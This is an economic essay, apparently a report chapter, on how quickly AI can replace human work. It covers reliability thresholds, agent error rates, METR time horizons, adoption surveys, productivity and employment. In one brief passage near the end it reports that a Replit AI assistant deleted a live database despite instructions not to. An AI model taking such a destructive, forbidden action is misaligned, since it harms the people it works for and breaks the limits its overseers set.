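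Data are harder to get. A drop-in worker could see an employer's files as any employee does, but its supplier may not be allowed to combine data from different banks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies an economy in which using AI produces the data that improve it and extend it to new tasks. Even when AI eventually takes over every task, the last ones take a long time, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a related result, that a larger model and more training replaced a good deal of labour at first and then much less, especially on difficult tasks. Both results concern AI that needs a lot of data for each task, and would largely not apply to AI that learned from as few examples as a person does.

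There is also direct evidence that earlier investments still matter. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied American firms that offered more remote work during the pandemic because of labour-market pressure. A ten-percentage-point rise in a firm's remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 increased the share of its job advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points in the following two years. Remote work had led firms to invest in shared data, cloud systems and technical staff, which made AI easier to adopt.

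Schubert's result supports the view that AI needs complements, at least for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Firms that advertise for AI skills are looking for people to use a tool, so their advertisements reveal little about AI that needs no skilled user. The firms that moved their work online also made many of the changes that a drop-in AI worker would need, since an AI that works over a network can do any job that a colleague already does from home.

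Liability would remain an obstacle even if AI learned as well as a person. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists it, along with the costs of checking and integration, among the reasons firms do not replace people in every task that AI can do. AI cannot lose a licence for negligence as an engineer can, so the company that uses it or the company that makes it has to accept the risk. Insurers need records of past losses to price that risk, and those records can come only from use. But this obstacle is large only in some work. Nobody needs a licence to translate a brochure or draft a marketing plan, and a licensed professional can sign for work that AI has done.

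Of the four causes of delay, the need for physical capital is the hardest to remove. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would keep some work even with unlimited computing power if there were at least one essential physical task that machines could not do at any price. Cheap, skilful robots would remove that limit, but factories would first have to build hundreds of millions of them. AI also depends on physical capital. A country can copy a model at almost no cost, but each copy needs chips and electricity to run, and power stations take years to build.

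### New firms instead of reformed ones

An established firm's habits delay a technology only until a competitor without those habits takes its customers, which is why Byrnes's point about founding companies matters. A new insurer could organise its claims department around AI from the start, automating long sequences of steps without interruption and with no old software to replace. It could also take on a million customers without recruiting and training a thousand clerks. The need to hire and train staff has limited how fast new companies can grow.

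In the computer age, new firms took about two decades to employ a large share of American workers. Firms staffed largely by AI could increase their output much faster while employing very few people, so employment figures would be a poor measure of their growth. They would still need customers who trust them, money to cover early losses and, in insurance, a licence and records of past claims. Established companies own many of those records and have no reason to share them.

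How long AI takes to spread would then vary greatly between industries. Software, advertising, design, translation and much of consulting need little equipment and few permits, and a customer can change supplier within a month. In these industries, AI seems more likely to spread within a few years of the arrival of drop-in workers than to take decades. Hospitals, electricity networks and construction companies need buildings, machines and official approval, so skilled mental work probably accounts for much less of their delay. In government, new competitors usually cannot enter at all.

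## How reliable AI must be before it can replace human work

A new company staffed by AI would still have to decide which work it could leave unchecked. An insurer gains little from AI that settles claims in seconds if a clerk must then read every file. AI becomes a drop-in worker only when its employer can stop checking its work. How often the AI must be right before that makes sense depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do.

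### The reliability threshold

Suppose an employer pays a person *w* to do a task, and the person gets it right with probability *h*. An AI system costs *c* per task and succeeds with probability *p*. Every error costs the employer *L*, whoever makes it. On average the person costs *w* + (1 − *h*)*L* per task and the AI costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*, so it is cheaper to let the AI work without review when

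*p* > *h* − (*w* − *c*)/*L*

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold. A clerk who approves large payments might cost $100 per payment and get 99.8% of them right. If AI costs $5 per payment and an error costs $100,000, the threshold is 99.8% − 0.095%, or about 99.7%. The AI can make up to 295 errors in 100,000 payments, compared with the clerk's 200, without costing the employer more overall, because it saves $95 on each payment.

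Cheaper AI hardly changes this result. Even free AI would lower the threshold only from 99.705% to 99.7%. The cost of an error matters much more. The threshold is 90.3% when an error costs $1,000 and below 5% when it costs $100, because the employer can then afford to throw away nearly everything the AI produces.

Most employers who use AI today have someone check its work. Suppose each review costs $20, and a clerk redoes the task whenever the reviewer finds a mistake. The table shows how often the AI must succeed for this to cost less than leaving the task to the clerk.

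| Loss per error | No review | Review that catches every error | Review that misses 5% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| $1,000 | 90.3% | 25% | 48% |
| $10,000 | 98.9% | 21% | 85% |
| $100,000 | 99.7% | 8% | 95% |

If each error costs $1,000, AI that is right half the time is worth using as an assistant, but it must be right nine times in ten before it can replace the clerk. AI can therefore assist people for years before it replaces them. The very low figures for perfect review are a little misleading, because nobody in the example reviews the clerk's own work, and human reviewers are rarely perfect. Reviewers also tend to pay less attention when the AI is usually right.

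*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Google engineers left a model alone for 11 hours to find ways to speed up a large program. The model's work was easy to check because nearly 17,000 automated tests could show whether a change had broken anything. The engineers then accepted two of the model's optimisations and rejected four. That rejection rate would be unacceptable in an employee, but the two accepted changes cut the time the program needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%.

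Reviewing a legal opinion or a research plan can take almost as long as writing one. If the review in the example cost $95 instead of $20, it would eliminate the saving on any low-stakes task. In such work, AI has to be almost reliable enough to use without review before it is of much use.

### How errors compound

AI agents that work for hours take many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. To reach the 99.7% threshold over 100 steps, it must get 99.997% of steps right.

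The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes how one mistake spread. On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it.

People complete long projects despite making frequent mistakes, because they catch most of them. An AI agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten would get through 100 steps about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it caught none. Success rates on long tasks can therefore rise quickly even if the AI makes as many mistakes as before.

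The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of compounding errors, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The minutes are those a skilled person would need, as in METR's time horizons. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

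*P*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>

and the longest task it can complete with success rate *p* is

*T*<sub>*p*</sub> = *T*<sub>50</sub> × ln *p* / ln 0.5

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table applies Ord's model to these figures, assuming that horizons at every success rate double equally fast.

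| Success rate | Time horizon in November 2026 | Months until it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 0 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 |
| 99.7% | 7 minutes | 22 |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 28 |

An AI system that succeeds half the time on tasks involving more than three days' work can therefore do only seven minutes' work at the standard the payments clerk has to meet. But cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes only about 3.3 doublings in the length of task AI can complete, or about one year if the trend continues at its current pace.

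### How well the model fits

Ord's model implies that the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR's measurements often show a wider gap. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would have predicted 44 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's earlier o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, also a wider gap than the model predicts.

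The likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some kinds of task and nearly always fails at others, its average success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer but is below 100% even on very short ones. If the leading models of late 2026 have the same spread as GPT-5, their 99% horizon would be between 3 and 6 minutes, depending on the fitted curve, and would take about two years, rather than 16 months, to reach 8 hours.

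A wide gap can also help employers, because when failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work, a firm can identify those kinds and give the AI everything else.

Critics have also questioned the horizons themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer scores METR's original tasks and that few of them penalize a single mistake. Witkin also notes that no model then tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half. METR had only about three human completion times for each of the main tasks, mostly from people in its employees' professional network, whom it paid by the hour. On problems from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. If the outsiders were slow, METR has overstated how much skilled work AI can do.

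METR's data on how long people take is weakest for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest (METR 2026).

These are serious objections to taking "27 hours" literally, but they matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the estimates of how long tasks take humans as uncertain. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach any given level only about a year later than the table suggests.

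An error in the doubling time would matter far more, and there are two reasons to suspect one. First, Witkin argues that specialists would save the most time on long tasks, so using their times would compress the scale and make progress look slower. METR may also have used stronger people for harder tasks, a similar bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Second, Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 99% horizon might therefore rise very fast at first and then slow down.

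People also fail at long tasks, which lowers *h* and therefore the threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which AI is more reliable than the people METR tested. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend pointed to human-level reliability in 2026 or 2027. But the people METR tested were unfamiliar with the work. An employee who knows the job fails less often, so the threshold in a real firm is higher than this comparison implies.

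### Work that is hard to score

METR measures its time horizons on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on answers that a computer marks. Judgment is harder to train this way, because it may take months to find out whether, say, a research direction was good.

For its November report, METR added tasks that people have to grade. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also fell short at designing AI evaluations, although METR's staff judged newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models' judgment is improving, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

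AI is less reliable at work that requires judgment. Such work is also expensive to check, so employers cannot easily use review to make up for AI's mistakes.

### Accuracy and reliability

An average success rate leaves out much of what an employer needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general office-assistant tasks and one of airline customer service. Arvind Narayanan also took part in the work. They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

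- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its actual success
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially and overall reliability only slightly.

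Consistency makes a large practical difference. Two agents might each complete 80% of their tasks, but one always succeeds at the same 80 out of 100, while the other has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, the steady agent scores 1 for consistency and the erratic one 0.36. An employer can learn which 80 tasks to give the steady agent and stop checking them, but would always have to check the erratic agent's work.

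Predictability has a similar use because, if an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, a firm can send only those cases to a person. The agent then needs to meet the reliability threshold only on the rest.

On the Princeton research group's leaderboard, accuracy on the office-assistant tasks rose from 52.5% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79.2% with the later Gemini 3.5 Flash, so failures fell by more than half. Consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.75, while predictability rose more, from 0.71 to 0.80.

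These results are good evidence that firms could not yet leave such agents unsupervised, but weaker evidence that reliability will keep lagging. All 15 models are older than the leading systems of late 2026. The scores also deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, but the threshold for replacing human work depends on how often the AI succeeds, so gains in accuracy count fully toward it. At very high accuracy the two converge, because an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time at every task must be consistent.

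### What OpenAI and Google measured on their own work

The most realistic data come from two AI developers that recorded how their systems performed on tasks assigned by their own staff. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published success rates in November, in a second report with the same main title.

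| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI, which reported these figures, also says the mix of tasks changed over the same period, so the improvement could come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

OpenAI's figures do not fit a constant failure rate. Ord's model, which assumes one, predicts that an agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks of a certain length will succeed at 21% (0.46 × 0.46) of tasks twice as long. OpenAI measured 35%. The kind of work seems to matter more than the length of the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

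The agents also fail at some short tasks, so their horizon at 80% success is very short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal figures with estimates based on METR's benchmark. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

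This is the strongest evidence against reading METR's horizons as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary job. But neither company has shown how often a person would succeed at the same tasks without asking questions or getting help. Some of the requests may have been vague or impossible. If one task in ten were impossible, no AI could exceed 90%, and failing at those tasks would not make a person unreliable. The benchmark leaves out the complications of real work, while the internal data don't separate the AI's own failures from those caused by faulty instructions.

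OpenAI's results imply very different dates for 99% reliability, depending on how they are extrapolated. On tasks of 2 to 4 hours, the failure rate fell from 77% to 54% between March and October, a relative drop of 30% in seven months. If it kept falling by 30% every seven months, it would reach 1% after about six and a half years. If instead the odds of success kept growing by the same factor every seven months, the failure rate would reach 1% in less than three years. The second assumption matches the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its own results, but two measurements are too few to tell which is right.

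For now, both companies keep people in charge. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that humans remain involved in AI research even though AI is automating some parts of it.

### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars show how long it can take to get from an impressive demonstration to a reliable service. In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Google began its own project in 2009. In 2020, fifteen years after the race, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the general public, but only in part of Phoenix.

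A system that learned as efficiently as a teenager could skip most of those years of gathering data, as the AI Futures Project argues. But its developer would still have to prove that it drove safely. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n* deaths per mile. A company would therefore need some 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, however quickly the cars had learned to drive. Crashes with injuries are dozens of times more common than fatal ones, so a company could measure their rate sooner, but that rate is an imperfect guide to the rarest accidents.

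Governments can license teenagers after a short driving test because they have a century of records on how people who pass it go on to drive. These records show that new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, which the public accepts because driving is the only way to gain experience. A new AI system has no such history, and it might drive perfectly for an examiner and then fail in a way no person would.

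The loss from an error can also far exceed the damage it causes. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because regulators said the company had withheld video of the accident. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. For such a company, *L* can be the value of the whole business, which puts the threshold practically at *h*. All the cars in a fleet also run the same software, so a software fault affects every car, although engineers can fix them all at once.

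### Diagnosing and prescribing

Microsoft has tested its system MAI-DxO on simulated cases, in which the system asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. Even if such a system diagnosed 80% of cases correctly and physicians only 50%, that result would not show whether it could work without a physician.

If these rates held in hospitals, the system would pass the threshold however much harm an error did, as long as it was cheaper than a physician and its errors were no worse. The physicians would be wrong 50% of the time and the AI 20%, so the AI would lose its advantage in safety if its average mistake did at least 2.5 times as much harm as theirs. A simulation can't measure that harm, because no patient suffers from a wrong answer. It also supplies the facts in words, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a symptom.

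Regulators can let AI do tasks in which mistakes do little harm (a small *L*) before it is safe enough for riskier ones. Utah already lets AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines taken by patients with chronic conditions. A renewal is fairly safe because a doctor has chosen the medicine and the patient has been taking it.

A regulator could also loosen review in stages. Suppose it let AI prescribe skin creams for acne, with physicians checking every prescription at first and only a sample later. If the AI makes no serious error in the first 100 patients, its true error rate is probably below 3%, or below 0.6% after 500. Showing that it meets a 99.7% threshold would take about 1,000 patients without an error. That may be enough for acne, but a drug that could kill one patient in 10,000 would need a trial of about 30,000.

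### A lasting brake or a delay of a few years

Developers first have to make AI reliable enough to replace human work, and users then have to find out that it is. If METR's trend continues, AI will reach 99% success on a day's work in one or two years. Based on OpenAI's internal figures, it could take three to seven years to reach 99% even on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. Both estimates are far shorter than the forty years that factories took to electrify. AI may take longer to become reliable at work that requires judgment, but models are improving there too.

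How long an organisation needs to establish whether an AI system is reliable enough depends on how many tasks it can observe and how soon it discovers errors. An insurer that handles 1,000 small claims a day could collect enough evidence for a 99.7% threshold within days if errors showed up at once. A firm of tax advisers might wait years for an audit to reveal them. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No airline could fly enough hours to demonstrate that, so engineers rely on analysis, duplicate systems and experience with earlier designs.

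Fast progress makes this second wait worse in one respect. If developers replace their best model every few months, no version is in use long enough for people to build up a record of its rare failures, and evidence about the old version applies only partly to the new one. A hospital might reasonably keep a proven model that is a year out of date, as airlines keep flying proven aircraft.

Organisations can also lower the reliability threshold by making mistakes less harmful. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A company with a recent backup can recover from such an error in an hour instead of going out of business. Banks can delay large transfers so there is time to cancel them, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification instead of waiting to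 see whether it fails. These safeguards are another complementary investment, but AI can do much of the work of building them.

The reliability threshold is therefore likely to delay AI by a few years at most in office work where mistakes do little harm and are soon noticed. The delay could last decades in surgery, aviation and the control of power grids, even for AI that is better than any person, unless regulators start to accept evidence other than a long record of use. The threshold is lowest where a failed attempt wastes only computing time and an automatic test can catch it, as in much of AI research.

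## How fast AI is being adopted now

In most jobs AI is not yet reliable enough to work unchecked, so the surveys of 2026 mainly measure its use as an assistant. They cover four quantities that are easy to confuse: how many people have used AI, how much working time involves it, how far firms have reorganised around it, and how much more the economy produces as a result. The first two can differ widely. The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), an early American survey, estimated that about 40% of adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The estimate for adults was later raised to 45%.

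### People and working hours

By May 2026, 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's St. Louis Fed column, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). For their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), they ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who answer yes rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, with most of the increase in the last year.

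Someone who uses a chatbot once a month can truthfully answer yes to that question. Only 39% had used AI for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half had used AI in their jobs at some point in the year, and 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

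AI assisted 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If the people who used it in a given week worked average hours, it assisted about 16% of their working time, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. It saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.6%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates the time saved by asking users how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. Few people can know that accurately, so the trend is more informative than the level.

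A few users account for much of the time saved with generative AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that users worked 3.8% less on average, but about half of them saved almost no time. A small group saved more than 20%, and an even smaller group took longer with AI, perhaps because they were still learning to use it or had to correct what it wrote.

The St. Louis Fed column describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The survey showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped them complete. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But among the people who do a given task, the share using AI for it exceeded half for fewer than 3% of tasks and never reached 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job.

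Some of the gaps between predicted and actual use fit an account based on institutions and liability. Researchers who rate jobs by how much AI could help with them predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do. Occupations built around sensitive records generally adopt AI less than predicted, according to the St. Louis Fed column. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it about twice as much as predicted. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, even among people who do similar work.

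### Four technologies on one clock

Whether 45% of workers is a lot depends on how quickly people took up earlier technologies. In the November 2026 paper that also measured the jobs created by new firms in the computer age, Esposito and Zhang compare four technologies by counting the years since what they consider each one's first usable product. They start electricity in 1896, with the transmission line from Niagara Falls; the personal computer in 1977, with the first mass-market machines; the internet in 1995, with its commercial opening; and AI in February 2019, with the release of GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI.

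| Technology | Measure | Level by age |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Share of factory power from electric motors | 10% at 8 years |
| Personal computer | Workers using a computer at work | 25% at 7 years, 46% at 16 |
| Internet | Workers using it at work | 16% at 2 years, 26% at 5, 42% at 6 |
| Generative AI | Workers using it for their jobs | 33% at 5 years, 45% at 7 |

Measured this way, AI has spread much faster than the computer and about as fast as the internet. Esposito and Zhang also date each technology's breakthrough (the microprocessor in 1971, the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012) and its first mass-market standard (the IBM PC in 1981, ChatGPT in 2022). The gaps between these stages were almost the same for both technologies, so whichever stage we count from, AI in mid-2026 is about as old as the computer was in 1984, when 25% of workers used one.

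The comparison with the internet is less reliable. Hardly anyone outside research used GPT-2 for work, so one could reasonably match the opening of the commercial internet with the release of ChatGPT instead. AI would then have taken three and a half years to reach 45%, compared with between 16% and 26% for the internet at the same age. The 42% figure is also odd because internet use at work jumped by 16 points between 2000 and 2001 and then did not grow for two years, which may mean that the survey's counting method had changed.

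The choice of start date matters even more for electricity. Niagara came thirteen years after American manufacturers began to use electric motors. If we count from those first motors, electricity powered almost nothing when it was as old as AI is now.

Counting users also overstates how fast AI is being adopted compared with earlier technologies. An office in 1984 had to buy a computer, find room for it and teach somebody to operate it, so a worker who had one probably used it a good deal. In 2026 a worker can try AI in a minute on a computer that is already on the desk. Nobody recorded what share of working hours computers or the internet assisted when they were as new as AI is now. The nearest equivalent is electricity, which supplied 10% of factory power after eight years. AI's share after seven years is no higher, at 6.3% of working hours. Although the units differ, depth of use gives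 much less reason than the number of users to think that AI is being adopted at record speed.

### What businesses report

The official source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Esposito and Zhang report that use by that measure rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. When the Census Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function" in November 2025, the figure rose at once to 17%. A chart joining the two series would show a surge that came only from the change in wording. Under the new question, use reached 24% in October 2026.

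Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms in early 2025 planned to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% were. In spring 2026, firms expected a rate of about 22% by the autumn, and the actual rate was 24%.

The survey gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, which lowers the average adoption rate. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. By sector, 40% of information firms used it, compared with 14% of retail firms.

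*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how these firms use AI, based on answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly a tenth of those the Census Bureau asked. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in some business function, and those firms employed 32% of the workforce. Firms where employees used AI in their own tasks employed 41% of the workforce, which is much closer to what workers report. Some of the gap between 32% and 41% comes from employees using AI that their firm never formally adopted.

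Most firms that use AI have not reorganised much around it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Among the firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

Reorganisation is hard to compare across technologies, but factories had not reorganised much around electricity at a similar stage either. In 1904, eight years after Niagara Falls began supplying power to Buffalo, several leading toolmakers still designed most of their lathes to be driven by belts.

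### ChatGPT inside organisations

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations, and covers those that signed up between January 2024 and March 2026. All five authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, but no outsider could have obtained such detailed data.

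Use of ChatGPT Enterprise, measured in output tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Some of this growth came from new customers, but about half came from organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, which increased their use nearly fourfold. A survey that only counted adopters would have missed that increase, because these organisations were adopters throughout.

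Use also accelerated in early 2026 in every group of customers at once, whether they had signed up two years or six months before. If each firm had to learn and reorganise separately, we would expect firms that started earlier to accelerate earlier. A simultaneous jump suggests a common cause, such as a better model. However, use is measured in tokens, which track the length of what the model writes rather than its value, so a new model that gives longer answers would produce the same pattern.

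Other findings fit the view that AI needs complements. Chatterji and colleagues matched some of the accounts to the financial records of American public companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter had 424. Firms that had spent more per employee on administration, research or software by 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT after its release. Schubert's firms with remote workers followed the same pattern. But the link with administrative spending was no longer statistically significant when Chatterji and colleagues excluded technology companies and other research-intensive industries. And non-adopters may have been using a competitor's product.

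Six months after organisations adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, its use had spread well beyond technical staff. In the average firm, engineers and other technical workers made up about 11% of weekly users and executives 9%. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. More than half of users wrote documents with it, and many also used it for research, planning, legal questions or data analysis. In these uses, people mostly consulted it as an assistant and seldom handed over a whole job.

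OpenAI also offers these customers an agent, Codex, which can program on its own. Up to March 2026, ordinary chat and similar tools still produced the overwhelming majority of the tokens. The study ends before the models of late 2026 came out, so agents may have a larger share now.

Spending also shows the gap between firms that use AI and firms that hand work to it. TechInformed reports data from Ramp, which manages spending for more than 70,000 American businesses. In July 2026, 56% of them paid for AI, more than twice the official rate, probably because firms that choose Ramp are keener than most on new software. The median firm that paid for AI spent $12 a month per employee, too little to buy everyone a standard subscription. The top 1% spent $7,401 a month per employee, or nearly $89,000 a year, more than a typical American salary. Some of those firms must be running agents on a large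 scale, but others are probably buying computing power to build AI products for their own customers.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that American workers and firms use AI considerably more than European ones. Differences in the mix of workers and firms explain an important part of the gap. Adoption is also correlated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use, which supports Ding's view that countries with access to the same technology can differ in how well they spread it.

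### Productivity and the data-centre boom

In the survey of working hours, the share of hours saved by AI grew by 0.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2026, or 0.4 points a year. If employers had turned all of those hours into extra output, AI would have added about 0.4 points to annual growth in output per hour, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026. An extra 0.4 points a year would matter a great deal over twenty years, but it is too small to detect in growth figures that often change by more than a point from one year to the next.

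AI's real contribution could be larger or smaller. People who finish early may take longer breaks, which would leave both their paid hours and their output unchanged. On the other hand, the J-curve implies that official figures miss some of what firms produce while they reorganise. Newsroom America reports that manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the quarter, compared with 3.6% for non-farm business as a whole. AI that mainly helps office workers would produce such a gap, but the gap could have many other causes.

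Earlier technologies had no obvious effect on national productivity when they were as old as AI is now, either. The computer was ten years old, by Esposito and Zhang's dating, when Solow complained that it was missing from the productivity statistics, and nearly twenty when productivity growth picked up. Electricity was about twenty-five when productivity in American factories rose sharply.

AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP) well before it makes anyone more productive, because GDP counts investment when it happens. GDP is consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres in a year, including $60 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $100 billion, imports rise by $60 billion, and GDP rises by $40 billion, even if the data centres go unused.

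An investment boom adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If the company spends another $100 billion the following year, GDP stays at its higher level but does not grow further. Whether the investment raises productivity later depends on what customers do with the computing power. When an insurer pays for AI, the fee is a cost of producing insurance, so national output rises only if the insurer produces more or frees people to produce something else.

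Esposito and Zhang cite Stanford University's AI Index, which put private investment in American AI at $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025. These figures mainly measure money that AI companies raised, not what AI added to GDP. They show that investors expect AI to pay off. Railway investors expected the same of railways in the 1840s, and their results were mixed.

### Jobs

If AI were replacing workers, employment would change before productivity did, at least in the occupations where AI is best. The studies Esposito and Zhang review have mixed results. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their data ruled out a change of more than 2% two years after adoption. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and other colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative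 to other workers. A monthly tracker from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which uses the same method, put the gap at 20% in August 2026, and at 7% for workers of all ages.

These results can all be true, because firms can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's hours. But the American decline followed a boom in technology hiring and a sharp rise in interest rates, so AI may not have caused all of it. Only 2% of firms in the survey by Bonney and colleagues said AI had led them to reduce employment.

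Esposito and Zhang compared 72 industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, existing workplaces lost jobs at about the same rate whether or not their workers were highly exposed to AI. The difference between more and less exposed industries was 2.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. New workplaces in exposed industries did not create noticeably more jobs either. However, two studies they cite found that AI had increased the number of new firms by 10 to 20% in the industries it suits best.

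They then used an economic model to work out what the absence of job losses rules out. If AI had suddenly made computing 50% more effective at producing acceptable work, paid hours would have fallen immediately by about 4.6%, but no such drop occurred. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, hours would dip by only 0.23% before recovering, which is too little to detect in payroll data. The jobs figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not suddenly replaced workers so far, but almost no evidence about whether a gradual replacement has begun.

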